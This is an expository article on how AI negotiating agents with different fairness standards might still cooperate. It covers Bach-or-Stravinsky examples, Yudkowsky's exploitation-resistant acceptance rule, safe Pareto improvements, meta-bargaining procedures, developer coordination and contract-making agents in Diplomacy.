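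Some policies exceed the claimed limit in this case. Suppose the inequity-averse player 1 starts at Stravinsky and keeps going there unless player 2 goes to Bach in the first round. If that happens, player 1 alternates between the concerts from the second round on, starting with Bach. The utilitarian player 2 starts at Bach and keeps going there unless player 1 goes to Stravinsky in the first round, in which case player 2 alternates in the same way. To complete the two pairs, the inequity-averse player 2 always goes to Stravinsky and the utilitarian player 1 always goes to Bach.

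Both pairs are equilibria. Triggering the alternation would reduce player 2's average payoff per round from 2 to at most 1.5 in the inequity-averse pair, and player 1's from 4 to at most 3 in the utilitarian pair. But when the inequity-averse player 1 meets the utilitarian player 2, they fail to coordinate once and then alternate for the rest of the game. With the discount factor of 0.96 that Stastny and colleagues used in this game, their average payoffs are about (2.90, 1.43), well above (2, 1) for both players.

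The trade-off therefore applies when builders choose the rule that favours their own side, which is probably the most common kind of disagreement. But a company that chooses a rule on principle and deploys it in many games will sometimes hold a standard that favours its partner. If the partner also holds a standard that favours the company, both agents can be robust without giving either player a reason to abandon its partner's target.

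### Disagreement about how to adapt

Adaptive agents may also disagree about how to adapt. They need to decide which standards to accept, how often to draw each one, and what counts as evidence that a partner is following another standard rather than defecting. Stastny and colleagues call a norm higher-order if the policies that comply with it are themselves norm-adaptive. In their framework, agents can have different higher-order norms, just as they can have different welfare functions. Adding another level doesn't guarantee agreement, because the agents could disagree about that level too.

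Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the probabilities creates another bargaining problem. In the draft's example, the protocol draws from the overlap with equal probabilities, but player 1 would rather have it draw the utilitarian function three times in four, which would give two flexible players payoffs of (3.5, 1.25). Stastny and colleagues also point out that randomising can be wasteful. If there were a third concert worth (3.5, 1.75), both players would prefer it to an even chance of Bach or Stravinsky.

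An adaptive agent with an unsuitable list can even do worse than a stubborn one. Suppose player 1 accepts the utilitarian and inequity-averse functions, while player 2 follows the Nash rule and alternates between the concerts. After each mismatch, player 1 picks one of its two functions at random, with equal probabilities. After each match, player 1 returns to the same concert while player 2 switches to the other. They meet in only a third of the rounds, and their payoffs average (1, 0.5). If player 1 went to Bach every time, they would meet in half of the rounds and average (2, 0.5). Player 1 accepts either concert, but neither of its functions would lead it to alternate.

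Stastny and colleagues respond to such problems partly by assuming that principals are reasonable enough not to insist on an outcome that no impartial welfare function would recommend. They consider this assumption minimal because principals know that insisting could lead to failure. It rules out some disputes, but not the one over the concerts, because each concert is an outcome that some impartial welfare function would recommend. In the draft, they say that accepting both functions seems reasonable because it is robust, even though it is exploitable. They admit that it is harder to say what is reasonable when there are many more welfare functions.

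Their more ambitious suggestion is to train agents to deliberate about the principles behind their standards, such as the axioms that distinguish one bargaining solution from another. This could help if the agents disagree because of a misunderstanding or because a builder never thought about the choice. But where the axioms conflict, the agents would still need a rule for ending the discussion. They might also disagree about facts or how their environment works, which no choice of welfare function can settle.

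Builders also may not have good reason to insist on equilibrium policies. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post, drops the assumption that agents will coordinate on an equilibrium. In its model, agents choose bargaining programs that can respond to each other's programs, and they can make partial commitments before settling on a program. For a builder in this situation, the value of a flexible policy depends on which partners the agent is likely to meet, so the builder can't dismiss the policy just because it isn't part of an equilibrium.

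But programs that respond to each other can also exploit flexibility in new ways. One program described in the post demands everything if it can prove that its partner would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half. An agent that always adapts would lose everything to it. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early to limits on how far it will adapt, and two such commitments can again be incompatible.

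In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) offer a partial solution for agents that can read each other's source code. Each agent keeps its usual program but adds a willingness to renegotiate if the usual programs would produce an inefficient outcome. Renegotiation can also stall if the agents favour different improvements. But DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player would always be willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. They reason that no player risks a worse deal by agreeing to go that far, however aggressively the other side bargains. In the concert game, this would guarantee the players at least (2, 1) without an agreement on how to adapt.

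## Agents that keep their own standard and limit the loss

An agent that accepts several standards rarely fails to cooperate, but it lets a stubborn partner choose the outcome. An agent could instead keep its own standard and accept a bargain it considers unfair only if its partner gains nothing from the unfairness. Yudkowsky (2013) described this idea in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

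### Bargains that cost both players something

Yudkowsky's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasts four rounds. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents know each other's source code and can use it to reach binding agreements. They get 12 each if both cooperate in every round and 8 each if both defect in every round.

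Suppose the partner will cooperate in only three rounds and wants the agent to cooperate in all four. The agent would get 9 and the partner 14. Although 9 is more than 8, Yudkowsky argues that the agent should refuse, because if it accepted, any partner that could read its code would offer it nothing better.

The agent therefore needs an outcome N that it considers fair, here (12, 12). Under Yudkowsky's rule, it may accept less than its payoff in N only if its partner also gets less than the partner's payoff in N. If bargaining fails altogether, the same condition applies with mutual defection in place of N, so the agent cannot give in to blackmail.

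Suppose the partner sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair. (The game can't produce exactly these payoffs, because a player who gives up 1 adds only 2/3 to the other's total, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Agreeing to (11, 13) would reward the partner for holding that standard. The agent can avoid this by agreeing to (10, 11) instead, because the partner then gets less than the 12 it could have had. The partner can accept for the same reason, because the agent gets 10 rather than the 11 it would get under the partner's standard. Both players still get more than the 8 each would get from mutual defection.

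To find such a bargain, the agent lists outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair, such as (100, 100), followed by (98, 99) and (96, 98). Each later entry is less fair to the agent and worse for the partner. The list ends well above the payoffs from mutual defection. The partner makes its own list, and unless one of them has a very skewed idea of fairness, they should be able to agree on an outcome somewhere in between.

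### Why a feigned standard earns nothing

A partner does best by accepting the first entry on this list. If it pretends to have a more self-serving standard, it can push the agent down to the third entry, but the partner then gets 98 instead of 100. The agent doesn't need to know whether its partner is sincere, because it responds the same way in either case.

A commenter on the post proposed a simpler version in which each player gets what the other thinks is fair for it. In the example, the agent would get 11 and the partner 12, which is better for both than (10, 11). But a player's own standard would then have no effect on its own payoff, so other commenters objected that it might choose the standard that hurts its partner most, or threaten to do so. Even a small loss at each step down the list gives the player a reason not to do this.

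### Fair sets

Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, turned the idea into a formal bargaining procedure for any number of players. Each player has a utility function and a fair set, which contains the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The procedure selects an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in every player's fair set.

This works only if the fair sets overlap. To ensure that they do, Garrabrant restricts their form. An outcome x lists a strategy for every player, possibly a randomised one, and player i's fair set must be

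F_i = { x : x_i is in f_i(x) }

where f_i(x) is a set of acceptable strategies for player i. This set must be convex and never empty. In addition, if a series of outcomes approaches x, and strategies acceptable at those outcomes approach some strategy, that strategy must be acceptable at x. Whatever the others do, each player then has some reply that protects it from exploitation in its own eyes.

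Under these conditions, Garrabrant can combine all the f_i into a single map to which Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies. The map's fixed points are exactly the outcomes in every player's fair set, so the theorem guarantees at least one such outcome. Maximising player 1's utility over these outcomes, then player 2's over those that remain, and so on, gives a Pareto-optimal one.

In one of Garrabrant's examples, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. Each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, so that it gets 1.1 and the other gets 0.8. For every unit it gets below 1.1, it wants the other to get 0.1 below 0.8. In the best outcome that both consider fair, each player gets u, where u = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − u), so u is about 0.77. If both had always cooperated, each would have gotten 1.

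Garrabrant proves that a mutually acceptable outcome exists, but not that players have a reason to be honest about their fair sets. The procedure may also leave several possible outcomes. In another example, player 2 considers any outcome fair as long as player 2 itself cooperates. Player 1 may then cooperate to any degree, and Garrabrant's procedure chooses among these outcomes arbitrarily.

### Accepting with a calculated probability

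A later variant of Yudkowsky's rule replaces the list of intermediate bargains with a random choice. Suppose the partner proposes an outcome that gives it x, although the agent thinks f would be fair for it, and the partner gets d if the agent refuses. The agent then accepts with a probability just below

(f − d) / (x − d)

so the partner expects slightly less than f and would have done better to propose the fair outcome.

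In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. People often refuse low offers. An agent that considers $5 fair would instead accept an offer of $4 with a probability just below 5/6, and an offer of $1 with a probability just below 5/9. With the $4 offer, the agent gets about $3.33 on average and its partner gets slightly less than $5.

### The two rules in the concert game

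In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, suppose player 1 thinks (4, 1) is fair and player 2 thinks (2, 2) is fair. If player 1 proposes Bach, it asks for 4 when player 2 thinks it should get 2, so player 2 accepts with a probability just under 1/2. The expected payoffs are then just under 2 for player 1 and just under 0.5 for player 2. If player 2 proposes Stravinsky, it asks for 2 when player 1 thinks it should get 1, so player 1 also accepts with a probability just under 1/2. Each player's expected payoff is then just under 1.

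In both cases the players miss each other half the time. They can do better with a lottery that satisfies both standards. Player 2's standard limits player 1 to just under 2, and player 1's standard limits player 2 to just under 1, so the best outcome under both is just below (2, 1). The limit that Stastny and colleagues derived for trained agents has the same payoffs, which again require the players to stay apart about a third of the time.

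The players lose less when their standards are closer. If player 1 thinks the fair share of rounds in which to hear Bach is p₁, and player 2 thinks it is a smaller share p₂, they have to stay apart in slightly more than (p₁ − p₂)/3 of the rounds.

| Player 1 considers fair | Player 2 considers fair | Best outcome is just below | Share of rounds apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 1/3 |
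| 4, 1 | 3, 1.5 | 3, 1 | 1/6 |
| 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 | 2, 1.5 | 1/6 |
| 3.1, 1.45 | 2.9, 1.55 | 2.9, 1.45 | 1/30 |

These outcomes require a shared lottery or an agreed schedule. In Garrabrant's procedure, players randomise independently, so they can't reach (2, 1) in a single round. The best mutually fair outcomes then lie on a curve from about (1.33, 1) to (2, 0.67), and the players prefer opposite ends of it.

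If each player holds the standard that favours the other, neither would feel exploited at any point on the Pareto frontier. An egalitarian player 1 thinks player 2 deserves 2, and a utilitarian player 2 thinks player 1 deserves 4. They therefore need something besides the rules to choose a concert.

Yudkowsky argues in the discussion that how far below 2 player 2 should hold a demanding partner depends on how many other agents would give in. Suppose player 1 meets many partners, most of whom think (2, 2) is fair. If it demands (4, 1) from everyone, it gains 2 with each partner who agrees and ends up a small margin below 2 with each of the others. If 1% of partners agree, a margin of about 0.02 is enough to make the demand unprofitable. If 10% agree, the margin has to be more than 0.22.

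### Replacing only the failed outcome

Agents can also limit the loss by bargaining as they would anyway and changing only what happens if they fail to agree. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider principals who send representatives to play a game and can't predict how they will play it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as the original instructions would have.

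In the main example, two countries want the same desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both commissions send an army to back their demands, there is a war. The countries therefore tell the commissions not to raise armies, but to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same choices, but no war follows if both demand the desert.

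The argument assumes that the representatives never choose a strictly dominated action, which is one that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. It also assumes that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must be able to see the other's instructions, and its own instructions must apply only if the other gives matching ones. Otherwise a country could profit by sending an army against an unarmed opponent.

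The concert game has no spare actions to use this way, since neither concert is strictly dominated. But Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a stronger method, in which the representatives first choose between meaningless tokens and the principals then carry out the outcome agreed for that combination. Here, each agent would write B or S. If the letters match, the players go to that concert, and if not, they hold a lottery worth (2, 1). This is a safe improvement only if the agents choose their letters as though a mismatch were still worth nothing.

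### Renegotiation between programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues use the same idea in the renegotiating programs described earlier. In the simplest version, two agents depart from their default programs only if both propose the same improvement.

DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their principals. The first slot gives the principals payoffs of (3, 1), the second (1, 3) and the third (1, 1), and they get nothing if the assistants choose different slots. Each principal might submit a program that always insists on that principal's favourite slot, expecting the other's program to yield. If both do this, no meeting takes place, but renegotiation could still move them to the third slot.

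DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of acceptable improvements, because requiring both programs to specify exactly the same improvement would bring back the original coordination problem. Each set can depend on the partner's program. A selection rule then picks an outcome that is efficient among those in both sets.

In the concert game, suppose the defaults lead to (0, 0). Player 1 can add to its set every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 2. Player 2 can add every outcome that gives player 1 exactly 2 and player 2 at least 1. The two additions overlap only at (2, 1), which is the source of the guarantee mentioned earlier. Player 1's addition never gives player 2 more than 1, the least player 2 gets at any efficient outcome, so player 2 has no reason to respond by withdrawing an outcome that player 1 would have preferred.

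The proof needs several conditions:

- The programs can read each other exactly, know all the payoffs, and can carry out joint lotteries.
- Players are certain that their partners won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate.
- They are also certain that if they add outcomes of the kind just described, their partners will at most add some of the same outcomes in response.
- If the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the current choice, the selection rule never makes either player worse off.
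- A player who expects the same payoff from two programs prefers the one that accepts more outcomes.

The renegotiation guarantee is a minimum payoff, whereas Yudkowsky's rule limits what a demanding partner can get. Both are (2, 1) here because each player's standard gives its partner the lowest payoff the partner could get in any efficient outcome. If player 2 considered (3, 1.5) fair, Yudkowsky's rule would allow nearly (3, 1), but the guarantee would still be (2, 1).

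DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the players aren't guaranteed much more than this floor, even if their programs renegotiate many times and each new outcome must improve on the last. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to eventually concede almost everything, as long as player 1 makes tiny concessions along the way. Player 1 then does best to offer only tiny concessions. If player 2 expects the same of player 1, they can finish barely above (2, 1).

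### How a softer failure changes the bargaining

A better fallback can make the agents more stubborn. In the announcement game described earlier, each player either insists on its preferred standard or accepts both. If renegotiation turns a failure into (2, 1), the payoffs become:

| | Player 2 insists | Player 2 is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists** | 2, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 is flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

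Insisting now never makes a player worse off, and it helps if the partner is flexible. If both insist, they get the (2, 1) that DiGiovanni and colleagues guarantee, which is less than the (2.67, 1.33) they could expect when failure gave them nothing and each insisted a third of the time. Improving the fallback only partway, to (1, 0.5), also lowers what they expect. In the mixed equilibrium they then insist half the time and expect (2.5, 1.25).

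This is consistent with the theorem, which compares a player's programs while holding the player's beliefs about the partner fixed. It also shows why Oesterheld and Conitzer want representatives to treat a failure as if it were as bad as before. A builder who follows their advice has to train an agent to bargain as though a mismatch were worth 0, although its principal would get 2. The partner also has to believe that the agent bargains this way.

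### Visible commitments and known payoffs

Yudkowsky's rule also needs a credible commitment. Once player 1 has proposed Bach, player 2 gets 1 by accepting and 0 by refusing. Refusing half the time makes sense only if player 1 could have known about this policy before proposing.

Agents that can read each other's code have this knowledge, but companies may not want to reveal their negotiators' code. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe improvements that rely on promises that others can check by watching the game. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. A promise to accept with a given probability is harder to check, because a single acceptance or refusal reveals little about that probability, though a partner could estimate it over 100 rounds. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that some existing tools could support partial versions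 of conditional commitment. Examples are smart contracts and climate bills that bind a country only if other countries pass suitable bills.

An agent also has to know its partner's payoffs to calculate an acceptance probability. If player 2 believes that Bach is worth only 3 to player 1, it accepts the proposal with probability almost 2/3. Player 1 then expects nearly 2.67, so it gains by insisting on Bach. If player 2 believes that Bach is worth 5, it accepts less than 2/5 of the time, which wastes more than necessary. Player 1 therefore has a reason to understate how much it likes Bach. An agent can protect itself by accepting less often when it is unsure, but then more deals with honest partners fail. The guarantee from renegotiation also depends on known payoffs, although DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that similar methods could work with private information.

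Yudkowsky adds that the agent must take its partner's other opportunities into account. If player 1 could spend its evening on something else worth 1, it loses less from a refusal, so player 2 has to lower its acceptance probability from 1/2 to 1/3. Repeated proposals create a similar problem. If player 2 makes a new random choice each time, player 1 will eventually get its way, so player 2 has to make one random choice for the whole negotiation.

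### Recovering the wasted surplus

The calculated refusals destroy some of the gains from cooperation, and the loss can be large when failure does great harm. Suppose that in a game of Chicken, a crash gives both drivers −100, and if only one swerves, it gets −1 and the other gets 5. An agent that considers 2 fair for its partner would swerve about 97% of the time against a partner that always drives straight. It would crash the remaining 3% of the time and expect about −3.8, compared with −1 if it always swerved. The crashes make driving straight unprofitable for the partner, so the agent can't simply agree to avoid them afterwards.

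In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) examine whether payments can recover some of this loss. They require the new game to have the same strategic structure as the old one in the players' real payoffs, meaning that each player's payoffs may change only by a shift and a positive scaling factor. The agents therefore don't have to pretend that a failure is worse than it is.

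Their results imply that the concert game has no such improvement without payments, and that with payments it has one that benefits only player 1. Bach's payoffs of (4, 1) must stay fixed because their total, 5, is already the largest. Player 2's other payoffs are 0 and 2. One is below 1 and the other above it, so any rescaling that raised one would lower the other. Player 1's other payoffs are both below 4, so both can be raised towards it. The best version gives (3, 2) when both agents choose Stravinsky and (2, 0) when they disagree. To produce (3, 2), the players go to Bach and player 1 pays 1 to player 2.

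Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. When the players could make payments, safe improvements existed much more often and were larger. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on one, because the players could divide the gains in more ways.

Their most ambitious proposal brings in an outside investor. In the concert game, the players would commit to go to Bach whatever letters their agents write down, then make payments so that each ends up with what the original game would have given them. This leaves a surplus of 5 if the agents disagree, since both players must then end up with 0, and a surplus of 1 if both agents choose Stravinsky. Before play, the players sell the investor the right to this surplus and share the price equally.

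Suppose an investor expects the agents to play the mixed equilibrium of a single round, in which they disagree with probability 5/9 and both choose Stravinsky with probability 2/9. The right to the surplus is then worth 5 × 5/9 + 1 × 2/9 = 3. If the investor pays 3 for it, the players' expected payoffs rise from (1.33, 0.67) to (2.83, 2.17), and none of the surplus is wasted. Disagreement still lowers the agents' payoffs by as much as before, so they have no new reason to insist.

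This only works if payoffs are transferable, like money. The players must also make no other commitments before the sale, and the investor must have no influence on how the agents play. The players can keep the price hidden until the game is over so that it doesn't affect the agents' expectations about each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume an equal split of the price, but any other split that gives both players something would also be a safe improvement, so the players could disagree about the split too.

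## Settling the standard before play

Agents with different standards waste some of the gains from cooperation through mismatches, misplaced punishment or calculated refusals. Their principals could avoid this by agreeing on one standard before the agents meet. But each principal prefers a standard that favours its own side, so they first have to bargain over bargaining rules. Economists call this meta-bargaining. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) credits van Damme's *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986) with the first model of it.

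### Removing excessive demands

In van Damme's procedure, each player names a bargaining rule, and its demand is the payoff that its own rule would give it. If the two rules select different outcomes, the procedure removes every outcome that gives a player more than it demanded. The players then apply their rules to what is left. If player 1 names rule f and player 2 names rule g, the set S of possible payoffs shrinks each round according to

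S(t + 1) = { x in S(t) : x₁ ≤ f₁(S(t)) and x₂ ≤ g₂(S(t)) }

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, suppose player 1 could spend the evening on something else worth 1, so the disagreement point is (1, 0). Player 1 names the Nash rule, which selects (3.5, 1.25), and player 2 names the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which selects (3.14, 1.43). Player 1 therefore demands 3.5 and player 2 demands 1.43. No outcome meets both demands, so the procedure removes all outcomes in which player 1 gets more than 3.5 or player 2 gets more than 1.43.

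The Nash choice stays where it was, because it is still available and the Nash rule satisfies contraction independence. The Kalai-Smorodinsky choice moves, because that rule depends on each player's largest possible gain over its fallback. That gain has dropped from 3 to 2.5 for player 1 and from 2 to 1.43 for player 2. Player 2 has lost the larger fraction, so the rule now gives it less.

| Round | Nash rule, named by player 1 | Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, named by player 2 |
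|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50, 1.25 | 3.14, 1.43 |
| 2 | 3.50, 1.25 | 3.33, 1.33 |
| 3 | 3.50, 1.25 | 3.42, 1.29 |
| 4 | 3.50, 1.25 | 3.46, 1.27 |

The gap roughly halves each round, and in the limit both players accept the Nash outcome, so Player 2 gains nothing by naming the other rule.

Van Damme proved a general version of this result for two players who may name any rule that is Pareto-optimal, symmetric, scale-invariant and risk-sensitive. A rule is risk-sensitive if a player never does worse when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. For example, in Kıbrıs's tariff negotiation, the Nash rule selects a tariff of 1/2 when both sides are risk-neutral. If the candidate country, which wants a high tariff, becomes risk-averse, the Nash tariff falls to 1/3 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff falls to 0.38.

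The theorem is that the Nash rule is the only one in this class that is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining game. Kıbrıs describes the result more strongly, as if both players naming the Nash rule were always the only equilibrium. The concert game with its original disagreement point, (0, 0), is a counterexample to that stronger claim. Dividing each player's payoffs by the most that player could get makes the game symmetric, so every rule in the class selects (3, 1.5). Both players naming the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is then also an equilibrium, because neither can change the outcome by naming another rule in the class.

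The procedure can also waste some of the gains. Suppose the disagreement point is (1, 0), player 1 names the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and player 2 names the Nash rule. Each has named the rule that favours the other, so player 1 demands only 3.14 and player 2 only 1.25. The procedure removes every outcome that gives either player more than it demanded, so they end up with (3.14, 1.25), although player 1 could have had 3.5 without player 2 getting less. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, points out that the procedure isn't always Pareto-optimal and proposes a modified version that leads to the same conclusions.

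### Demands that never converge

Permitted rules must be scale-invariant, which excludes the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, the two standards that caused most of the trouble between trained agents. If players name these rules anyway, the procedure can stall.

With the disagreement point at (0, 0), a utilitarian player 1 demands 4 and an egalitarian player 2 demands 2. No outcome gives player 1 more than 4 or player 2 more than 2, so none is removed, and the players make the same demands in every later round.

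Changing the numbers wouldn't help much. Both rules satisfy contraction independence, so each keeps its choice unless the procedure removes that outcome. When demands conflict, each player is asking for more than its partner's rule would give it, so the procedure never removes either choice. The same would happen if player 2 named the Nash rule against a utilitarian player 1, and their demands would never move from 4 and 1.5.

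Van Damme's procedure puts pressure on players by removing options. The players choose from a list of rules, and the Nash rule is the only one on the list whose result never depends on the removed options. A principal who believes that payoffs can be compared between people and that equal gains are fair would have no reason to accept that list.

*A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) avoids this restriction with a different procedure, which supports the Nash solution while letting any number of players name any bargaining rule. But the players would still have to agree to use that procedure.

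### Other procedures favour other rules

Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, resolve the same kind of dispute by improving the disagreement point instead of removing the best outcomes. They show that repeating the improvement leads to a point on the Pareto frontier. In a simple version, each player's new fallback is the smaller of the amounts it would get under the two rules.

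In the dispute between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, the new fallbacks are 3.14 and 1.25. The part of the frontier that still improves on both fallbacks is a short straight segment, and both rules select its midpoint, (3.32, 1.34). Under this procedure, player 2 gains by naming the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

The procedure also ends the dispute that stalled, but it settles on the utilitarian choice rather than a compromise. The utilitarian rule would give the players (4, 1) and the egalitarian rule (2, 2), so the new fallbacks are 2 and 1, the lower of each player's two payoffs. The utilitarian choice stays at (4, 1) because it doesn't depend on fallbacks. The egalitarian choice moves to (2.67, 1.67) because player 1 now starts from a better position. This raises player 1's fallback to 2.67, which moves the egalitarian choice again, and the process continues until both players choose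 Bach every time.

| Dispute | Removing excessive demands | Raising the fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nash against Kalai-Smorodinsky, from (1, 0) | 3.5, 1.25 | 3.32, 1.34 |
| Utilitarian against egalitarian, from (0, 0) | no agreement | 4, 1 |

The result therefore depends on the procedure as well as on the rules. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* describes a modified version of a procedure by Chun in which only the egalitarian rule is an equilibrium choice in every game. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) study a single procedure in which players can revise their claims or turn them into a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. This procedure leads to the Nash solution if it allows no revisions and to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if it allows all of them.

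Kıbrıs mentions an even more general result by Miyagawa, who designed a class of games that can produce the outcome of any rule that maximises a well-behaved function of the payoffs. A principal who understands these results will want the procedure that leads to its preferred rule, so the principals will disagree about the procedure for the same reason they disagreed about the rule.

### Agreements between builders

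Computer scientists have also considered leaving the choice to the people who build the agents. In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagine designers from different organisations meeting to agree on how their agents will negotiate. They distinguish the protocol, the public rules for making and accepting offers, from the strategy each designer privately gives its agent. The designers only have to agree on the protocol. If they choose it well, an agent can't gain by departing from a simple strategy, so even a self-interested designer will use it.

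The argument for a shared protocol is strong for companies that expect to meet repeatedly, because the protocol saves them from preparing for each other's tricks. It is weaker as an answer to normative disagreement, because any protocol that reliably produces agreements also divides the gains in some way. Designers who agree on the protocol have therefore at least partly agreed on a standard.

A natural protocol is for two agents to take turns making offers until one accepts. Kıbrıs reports a result by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky that, as the agents become very patient, the equilibrium outcome of this protocol approaches the Nash solution. A company that adopts alternating offers as a neutral format may therefore have adopted the Nash solution without noticing.

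Existing technical standards don't always settle what counts as cooperation. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, standardises how agents describe their abilities and exchange messages about tasks. It doesn't specify how agents should divide gains, so two negotiating agents could exchange every message correctly and still insist on different concerts.

Even explicit agreement on a family of rules can leave everything undecided. Kıbrıs describes weighted versions of the Nash rule, which allow for unequal bargaining power. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), such a rule maximises

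V₁^p × V₂^(1 − p)

where p is player 1's share of the bargaining power. In the concert game it selects (6p, 3 − 3p) for any p between 1/3 and 2/3. The lower value gives (2, 2), which is Stravinsky every time, and the higher value gives (4, 1), which is Bach every time. Principals who agree on a weighted Nash rule but not on p could still want any point on the frontier.

### Agreeing on a rule but not on the payoffs

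Once principals have fixed a rule, each has a reason to misreport the payoffs it uses. Suppose the builders agree on the ordinary Nash rule and ask each player to report how much it values each concert. Player 1 actually values Bach at 4 and Stravinsky at 2. If it claims that Stravinsky is worth only 1, the rule selects Bach in 5/6 of the rounds instead of half. Player 1's true payoff rises from 3 to 3.67, and player 2's falls from 1.5 to 1.17.

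Kıbrıs analyses a similar problem in the tariff negotiation. Neither side can observe how risk-averse the other is, so a risk-averse candidate facing a risk-neutral European Union can raise the tariff from 1/3 to 1/2 by pretending to be risk-neutral too. Pretending to be less risk-averse helps each side whatever the other reports, so both do it.

The two exaggerations do limited damage in that example because they cancel out when both sides really are equally risk-averse. But they may not cancel when one side is more risk-averse than the other. An agreement about the division rule therefore works best when the builders can also check the payoffs, for instance when the agents are bargaining over money or something else both sides can measure.

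In their 2021 draft, Stastny and colleagues say that principals could solve the concert problem by agreeing on a welfare function and on learning algorithms that maximise it. They think this may be easy in toy environments but is probably intractable for complex systems. They therefore call for methods that capture most of the benefit when principals can exchange only a little information, a problem researchers had already studied for agents with identical interests.

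### Why developers might fail to agree

*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges 2021) examines the problem for developers whose systems may one day bargain over very large stakes. Making each system faithful to its developer would not be enough to prevent conflict. Torges observes that both governments in the Cuban Missile Crisis would have regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, and they still came close to causing one.

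Torges argues that leaving the choice of a standard to the systems themselves is risky, because training may already have given them firm commitments. The systems could be much better than people at negotiating, but even those without such commitments would still have to bargain over the standard, just as their developers do. Torges allows that they might agree by deliberating about the axioms, but sees no guarantee that training will produce systems this reasonable.

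Developers don't know who will benefit from which rule, an advantage their systems may lack. The concert game shows how much this could help. Suppose two developers must choose a standard before they know which of their agents will be player 1. If each thinks both roles are equally likely, each expects 2.5 from Bach every time, 2.25 from alternating and 2 from Stravinsky every time, so both prefer Bach. They still agree unless one is more than 2/3 sure that its agent will be player 2.

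Torges adds that people tend to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about securing a slightly better deal. They also may not know where the Pareto frontier is, so they have less to fight over. They might settle on an inefficient agreement, but they are less likely to get stuck insisting on the best possible one.

These advantages depend on timing. A company that already knows its position in a market can predict which rule will suit it, so it is probably best to agree on a rule before anyone sees much need for one.

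Torges models the developers' situation as another game of Bach or Stravinsky. If one developer moves first and the other can see its choice, the second does best by following. If they move at the same time, they may fail to coordinate. Repetition doesn't necessarily help, because a developer may hold out for several rounds, hoping the other will give in. Torges thinks a close race between developers would resemble the simultaneous game, while releasing a series of improved systems would resemble the repeated one. In this model, coordination is nearly guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead.

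The developers might also arrive at compatible systems without trying. Two companies could release early versions that interact badly, then adjust them until they work together. Or both could buy the same negotiation module from a third party because it performs well. Sharing a module seems more dependable than sharing a training method. Torges notes that agents trained with the same method can still be incompatible because of random differences at the start of training, as with the LOLA agents in the concert game.

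Developers who want to coordinate can keep separate systems but give them compatible features, or they can build one system together. Torges doubts that developers using current methods could specify a decision rule directly, because the rule may exist only implicitly in a trained policy. They could more realistically agree on rewards, training environments or limits on what the agents may learn.

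### A shared deal rule in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy provides an example of separate agents with a common rule. Seven players compete for control of Europe and move at the same time, so they benefit from planning together but can also break their promises. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár and colleagues built agents that can agree on contracts that limit each agent's moves.

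The agents use the Nash solution to choose a contract, with no deal as the disagreement point. Suppose two players each have a 10% chance of winning without a deal. One contract would raise their chances to 19% and 12%, and another to 14% and 15%. The first adds more in total, 11 percentage points against 9. But its product of gains is 9 × 2 = 18, while the second contract's is 4 × 5 = 20, so the Nash solution selects the second.

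Kramár and colleagues found that agents able to make contracts did better than agents that could not. Agents that broke their contracts gained an advantage over honest ones, but this advantage became much smaller when honest agents punished them.

The contracts make these sanctions safer than the punishments in the asymmetric Coin Game, where an agent could punish its partner for following a different fair rule. In Diplomacy, both players have accepted the same list of permitted moves, so an agent only has to check whether its partner made a move the contract rules out, without needing to know the partner's reasons.

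The experiment is weaker evidence about how rival builders would come to share a deal rule, because one team designed the agents. Every player also had a natural unit of payoff, the chance of winning. Two companies would have to agree on both the rule and the units before their negotiating agents could use the same method.

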